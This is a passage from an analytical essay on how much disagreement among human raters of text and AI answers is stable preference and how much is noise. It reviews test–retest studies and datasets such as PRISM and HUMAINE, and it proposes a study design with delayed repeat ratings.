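Also, Keane and Wolpin calculated lifetime utility rather than observing it. The men were still in their twenties when the records ended, so the result depends on the model's predictions for the decades that followed.

### Errors that look like types

Estimated types can reflect errors in the rest of the model. Suppose a man has an accident at 19 that keeps him out of work for years. A model in which bad luck lasts only one year will tend to assign him to a type with poor prospects from the start, because nothing else in the model can produce such a long run of bad years. Some of the 90% could therefore be lasting luck that the model misclassifies as a difference present at 16.

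Models of raters can make the same mistake. Suppose every rater judges in exactly the same way, but half of them receive a batch in which 70% of comments are unsafe and the other half a batch in which 30% are. A model that ignores comment content will wrongly find two types of rater, one strict and one lenient. More ratings from the same batches would make the model more confident in these types. Adding an effect for each item can correct the mistake if enough items appear in both batches.

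The assumed distribution of differences also matters, especially when there is little data on each person. Many shoppers never buy some of the available products during a study. Rossi and Allenby point out that such records alone often don't give a finite estimate of a shopper's preferences, so the estimate comes largely from the model's assumptions about shoppers in general. A rater who has called all ten comments safe poses the same problem, because we can't tell from the ratings whether that person is fairly lenient or would accept almost anything.

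A model that assumes a bell curve pulls its estimates for such extreme people strongly towards the average, and may hide two distinct groups by pulling them together. A model with a few uniform types can represent separate groups, but not anyone more extreme than the most extreme types. Rossi and Allenby note that critics also find it implausible that customers fall into a few uniform segments, and favour a mixture of several bell curves, which allows for both separate groups and differences within them. Researchers could fit all three kinds of model to the same ratings and check which conclusions depend on the choice.

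The effect sizes from the economic studies don't apply to raters. Shoppers spend their own money and young men live with their career choices, while raters usually earn the same whichever answer they choose. Raters may therefore choose less carefully, which would make a smaller share of the differences between them stable.

But economic choices can also exaggerate how stable people's tastes are. A trained welder may keep welding because he has the skill, even if he has come to dislike the work, and a low-income household may buy the cheapest mayonnaise every week while preferring another brand. A rater's earlier ratings don't make the next one easier to give, so a consistent pattern is better evidence of how that person judges, provided it lasts. Economic panels follow people for months or years, whereas someone who rates 20 comments in a single sitting may look strict only because they were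 in a bad mood.

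## Repeated judgments and the limit set by inconsistency

Demographics, attitudes and latent types can only explain disagreement that would recur if the same people judged the same items again. The rest is noise, and researchers can measure it only by asking people to repeat their judgments. Few researchers do this. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found only 56 papers that reported how often raters agreed with themselves, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. More than half of the 56 were about machine translation, and just one was about abusive language.

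### How inconsistency limits prediction

Suppose a person choosing between two answers picks A with probability 0.8 every time. Over two occasions, they pick A twice with probability 0.64 and B twice with probability 0.04, so their choices agree 68% of the time. The best strategy for predicting their choice is to always predict A, which is right 80% of the time. Knowing the person's age, values or entire rating history can't improve on that. Only something that changes between occasions, such as the person's mood, could help predict the exceptions.

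In practice, researchers observe the agreement and have to work out the limit. If every choice is equally close, an agreement rate of c implies a limit of

(1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2

which is 80% when c is 68%. But people would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they were certain about 36% of the choices and tossed a coin for the other 64%. The best predictor would then be right about all of the first group and half of the second, or 68% overall. Other mixtures fall in between, so agreement of 68% puts the limit somewhere between 68% and 80%.

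The limit can be fairly high even when votes are very noisy. If half the population picks A with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, the stable difference between the halves explains only 36% of the variance in votes.

### The same items two weeks later

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran an experiment in which sixteen American crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. They judged whether texts were offensive, what sentiment a text expressed, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything. The last column of the table is calculated from the published agreement rates.

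| Task | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with another rater | Noise as a share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Whether a sentence follows | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
| Whether a word refers | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% |

When one person labels the same item twice, any difference between the labels is noise. Two people's labels can also differ because of a stable difference between the people. For offensiveness, people disagreed with themselves 25.6% of the time and with others 31.7% of the time, so noise accounts for about 81% of the disagreement between people (25.6 / 31.7).

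Demographics explain about 4% of all the disagreement in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. If the same share of that disagreement were stable, demographics would explain about a fifth of the stable part, or somewhat less after correcting for overfitting. Most of the stable disagreement would still be unexplained.

However, information about individual raters would have limited value. If all the texts were equally close calls, someone who knew how people in general judge each text could predict a rater's label up to 80% of the time. Also knowing every lasting fact about the rater would raise that limit to 85%.

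These are rough figures from 16 people, and Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose items that had divided earlier raters. People who remembered their earlier labels would look more consistent than they are, while a change of mind counts as noise. But a few careless raters can't explain the result, because every rater's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%. An earlier study of hate speech that Abercrombie and colleagues cite found self-agreement of 74.5% over a similar interval.

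Two of the papers in the review compared different delays between repeated judgments, one ranging from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month, and both found that consistency fell as the delay grew. Most of the papers that gave enough detail had repeated the items within a single session, which probably makes raters look more consistent than they are.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), raters labelled techniques of social influence in texts, then relabelled the texts after more practice. They agreed with themselves more than with one another (Krippendorff's α of 0.44 against about 0.32), but their self-agreement was still low. They also worked faster the second time, and the experts among them agreed with one another slightly more, so some of the changed labels may be improvements due to learning.

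### Close calls change most

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their characteristics in a new order each time. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average.

People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Two answers from the same person to the same choice would differ more often, roughly 11% to 32% of the time. These figures may be too low, because the usual answer is defined as whichever one the person gave more often. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would, on average, appear to give their usual answer 66% of the time.

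People changed their choices more often on close calls. They were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and significantly less so when the characteristics were evenly split. Keswani and colleagues also used each person's other choices to estimate how strongly that person would favour one patient over the other. People were less consistent when this estimated preference was weaker. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study of repeated moral choices, also found less consistency on controversial choices, particularly among people who seemed to find them difficult.

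Some of the change may have been gradual rather than random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Some people also relied on fewer characteristics as the study went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which from the choices alone.

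*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a task closer to raters' usual work. Ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of comparisons. With only 75 comparisons, the standard error is at least 5 percentage points. Switching to "about the same" also counts as a change, so people may have reversed their preference less than 32% of the time.

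People were again less likely to repeat a choice they had marked "slightly better" than one they had marked "much better", and the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. This reduces noise but leaves out the comparisons in which a small difference between groups is most likely to change which answer wins. Developers who record only the winning answer can't tell which votes are the least repeatable.

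### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeated judgments in PRISM. They found 44 cases in which a participant gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same message. One participant rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Large inconsistencies therefore occur, but these cases can't show how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Their broader figures conflict. The main text reports that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings for similar prompts (20%) were at least 15 points apart, while an appendix reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. Most pairs in the larger set are probably ratings of different answers to the same message, and preferring one answer to another is not inconsistent. PRISM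 has about 8,000 opening messages with up to four answers each, which would produce up to 48,000 such pairs.

Some of the 44 cases may not involve separate occasions either. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two answers from the same model at every turn. If the answers were identical, a participant would have rated the same text twice on one screen. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report the time between the ratings.

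They also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. But the average ratings of two prompts about sabotaging a nuclear reactor differed by 15 points, so raters as a group apparently saw a difference between them. Comparing paired ratings therefore measures sensitivity to wording as well as noise.

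Another measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary among prompts about one kind of harm with how much they vary among random prompts. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in this measure. But prompts about the same kind of harm can differ in severity, so even a careful rater's scores should vary. The result therefore doesn't establish that all groups are equally consistent.

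### The 66% limit in HUMAINE

Prolific's models correctly predict which of two chatbots a HUMAINE participant will prefer in about 66% of comparisons, excluding ties. The models use conversation features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from an AI judge. Tuning the models changed their accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and accuracy was the same for held-out raters. Models that used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, reached only about 59%.

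Prolific tried to improve the accuracy with latent preference classes, an AI judge and raters' past reasoning, but these changed it by at most about a point, and rater profiles didn't help either. Prolific also had a language model explain some of the choices and turned its explanations into new features, such as whether an answer named its sources. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model had been shown which answer won. When Prolific scored the features without revealing the winner, they lowered the accuracy by 1.4 points.

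Prolific writes that the remaining third may come from real signal its models miss or from people being inconsistent. It says that telling these apart would take a test–retest study, which it hasn't run.

The 66% is therefore the best accuracy so far, and the true limit could be much higher. All the attempts used much the same conversations, and their text may not show whether advice suited the participant's circumstances. A better shared model might also help, as it did for Chen and colleagues on PRISM.

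Repeating some of the comparisons would test whether 66% is the limit. If it is, people would agree with their own earlier votes between 55% of the time (if every vote were equally close) and 66% of the time (if they were certain about some votes and chose at random on the rest). Agreement clearly above 66% would mean that the models were missing something stable, provided people weren't just remembering their earlier votes. The 68% from ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is too imprecise to settle this, and it comes from different material.

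### Why the 65% factor doesn't confirm the limit

Prolific offers another argument that the limit is real. A single factor, roughly a general impression of which model was better, explains 65% of the variance in participants' five answers about each pair (the overall winner and the four narrower qualities). Prolific reasons that a predictive model can at best recover this impression, so 65% should be the upper limit on its accuracy. It says the match with 66% is "probably not a coincidence".

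But the similarity between the two figures is most likely a coincidence. The 65% measures how closely one person's five answers agree on one occasion, while the 66% measures how often a model correctly predicts one of those answers. Suppose every participant tossed a coin and clicked the same chatbot for all five questions. One factor would explain 100% of the variance, but nobody could predict the winner more than 50% of the time. Now suppose everyone picked the overall winner for reasons visible in the text but answered the other four questions at random. A model could then predict the winner perfectly, even though no single factor would explain much more than a fifth of the variance.

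The two numbers are also on different scales. When two outcomes are equally common, a model that guesses at random is right 50% of the time but explains none of the variance. By the same rough conversion as for the election predictions, 66% accuracy corresponds to explaining about 10% of the variance, and a model that explained 65% of the variance would be right about 90% of the time.

The factor analysis shows that the five answers largely express one judgment, so asking five related questions at once can't replace asking the same question on another day.

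### A design that separates types from noise

To separate stable differences between raters from noise and explain those differences, researchers need many raters judging the same items, repeat ratings after a delay, and detailed information about each rater. With the invented shares from the beginning (0.40 for items, 0.10 for strictness, 0.20 for rater-by-item differences and 0.30 for noise), two ratings of an item by the same person would correlate at 0.70, and two by different people at 0.40. The difference, 0.30, is the share due to stable disagreement. Comparing raters' averages would show that strictness accounts for 0.10 of this, leaving 0.20 for rater-by-item differences.

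Researchers could then let group effects vary by item and estimate how much of the 0.30 is explained by demographics and how much attitudes add. They could also infer latent types of rater from the first round and test them on the second. Any remaining stable disagreement would be unobserved heterogeneity.

A third session would help distinguish noise from gradual change. If the differences were only noise, the first and third ratings would agree as often as the first and second. If opinions were drifting, agreement would fall as the interval grew. Researchers should also vary the order of the answers, as Keswani and colleagues did with the patients, and include ordinary items as well as divisive ones.

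Repeats needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in another session. They estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to judge individuals, because even with 20 the standard error of one person's agreement rate is about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 raters, 20 repeats each would give a precise estimate of the average agreement rate, and the panel would also be large enough to test demographic predictions on held-out raters.

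A live chat is harder to repeat because the conversation would go differently. Researchers could instead have people rate saved transcripts of their own conversations some weeks later, and have others rate the same transcripts. Reading a conversation isn't quite the same as taking part in it, so everyone should also rate the transcripts twice.

Existing datasets each lack at least one part of this design:

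| Dataset | Raters | Shared items | Delayed repeats | Information about raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 17,280 | About five raters per comment | None | Demographics, attitudes, online habits |
| DICES-350 | 104 | All 350 conversations | None | Demographics |
| PRISM | About 1,400 | Almost none | A few by accident, interval unknown | Demographics, values, stated preferences |
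| HUMAINE | About 23,700 | None | None | Demographics, politics |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 | All 200 texts | After two weeks | Basic demographics |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | Six repeated choices | About every two days | Basic demographics for everyone |

Park and colleagues scored their predictions against participants' own consistency after two weeks. Their study has all four parts, but its participants answered survey questions and didn't judge AI outputs. The PRISM participants who returned for Kirk and colleagues' study held new conversations instead of rating their old ones again.

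Prolific is now recontacting HUMAINE participants to measure their psychology, decision-making, taste and attitudes to AI, which will give it much richer covariates. But unless it also asks them to judge some of their earlier conversations again, it won't be able to tell whether the votes these measures don't predict reflect stable tastes or noise.
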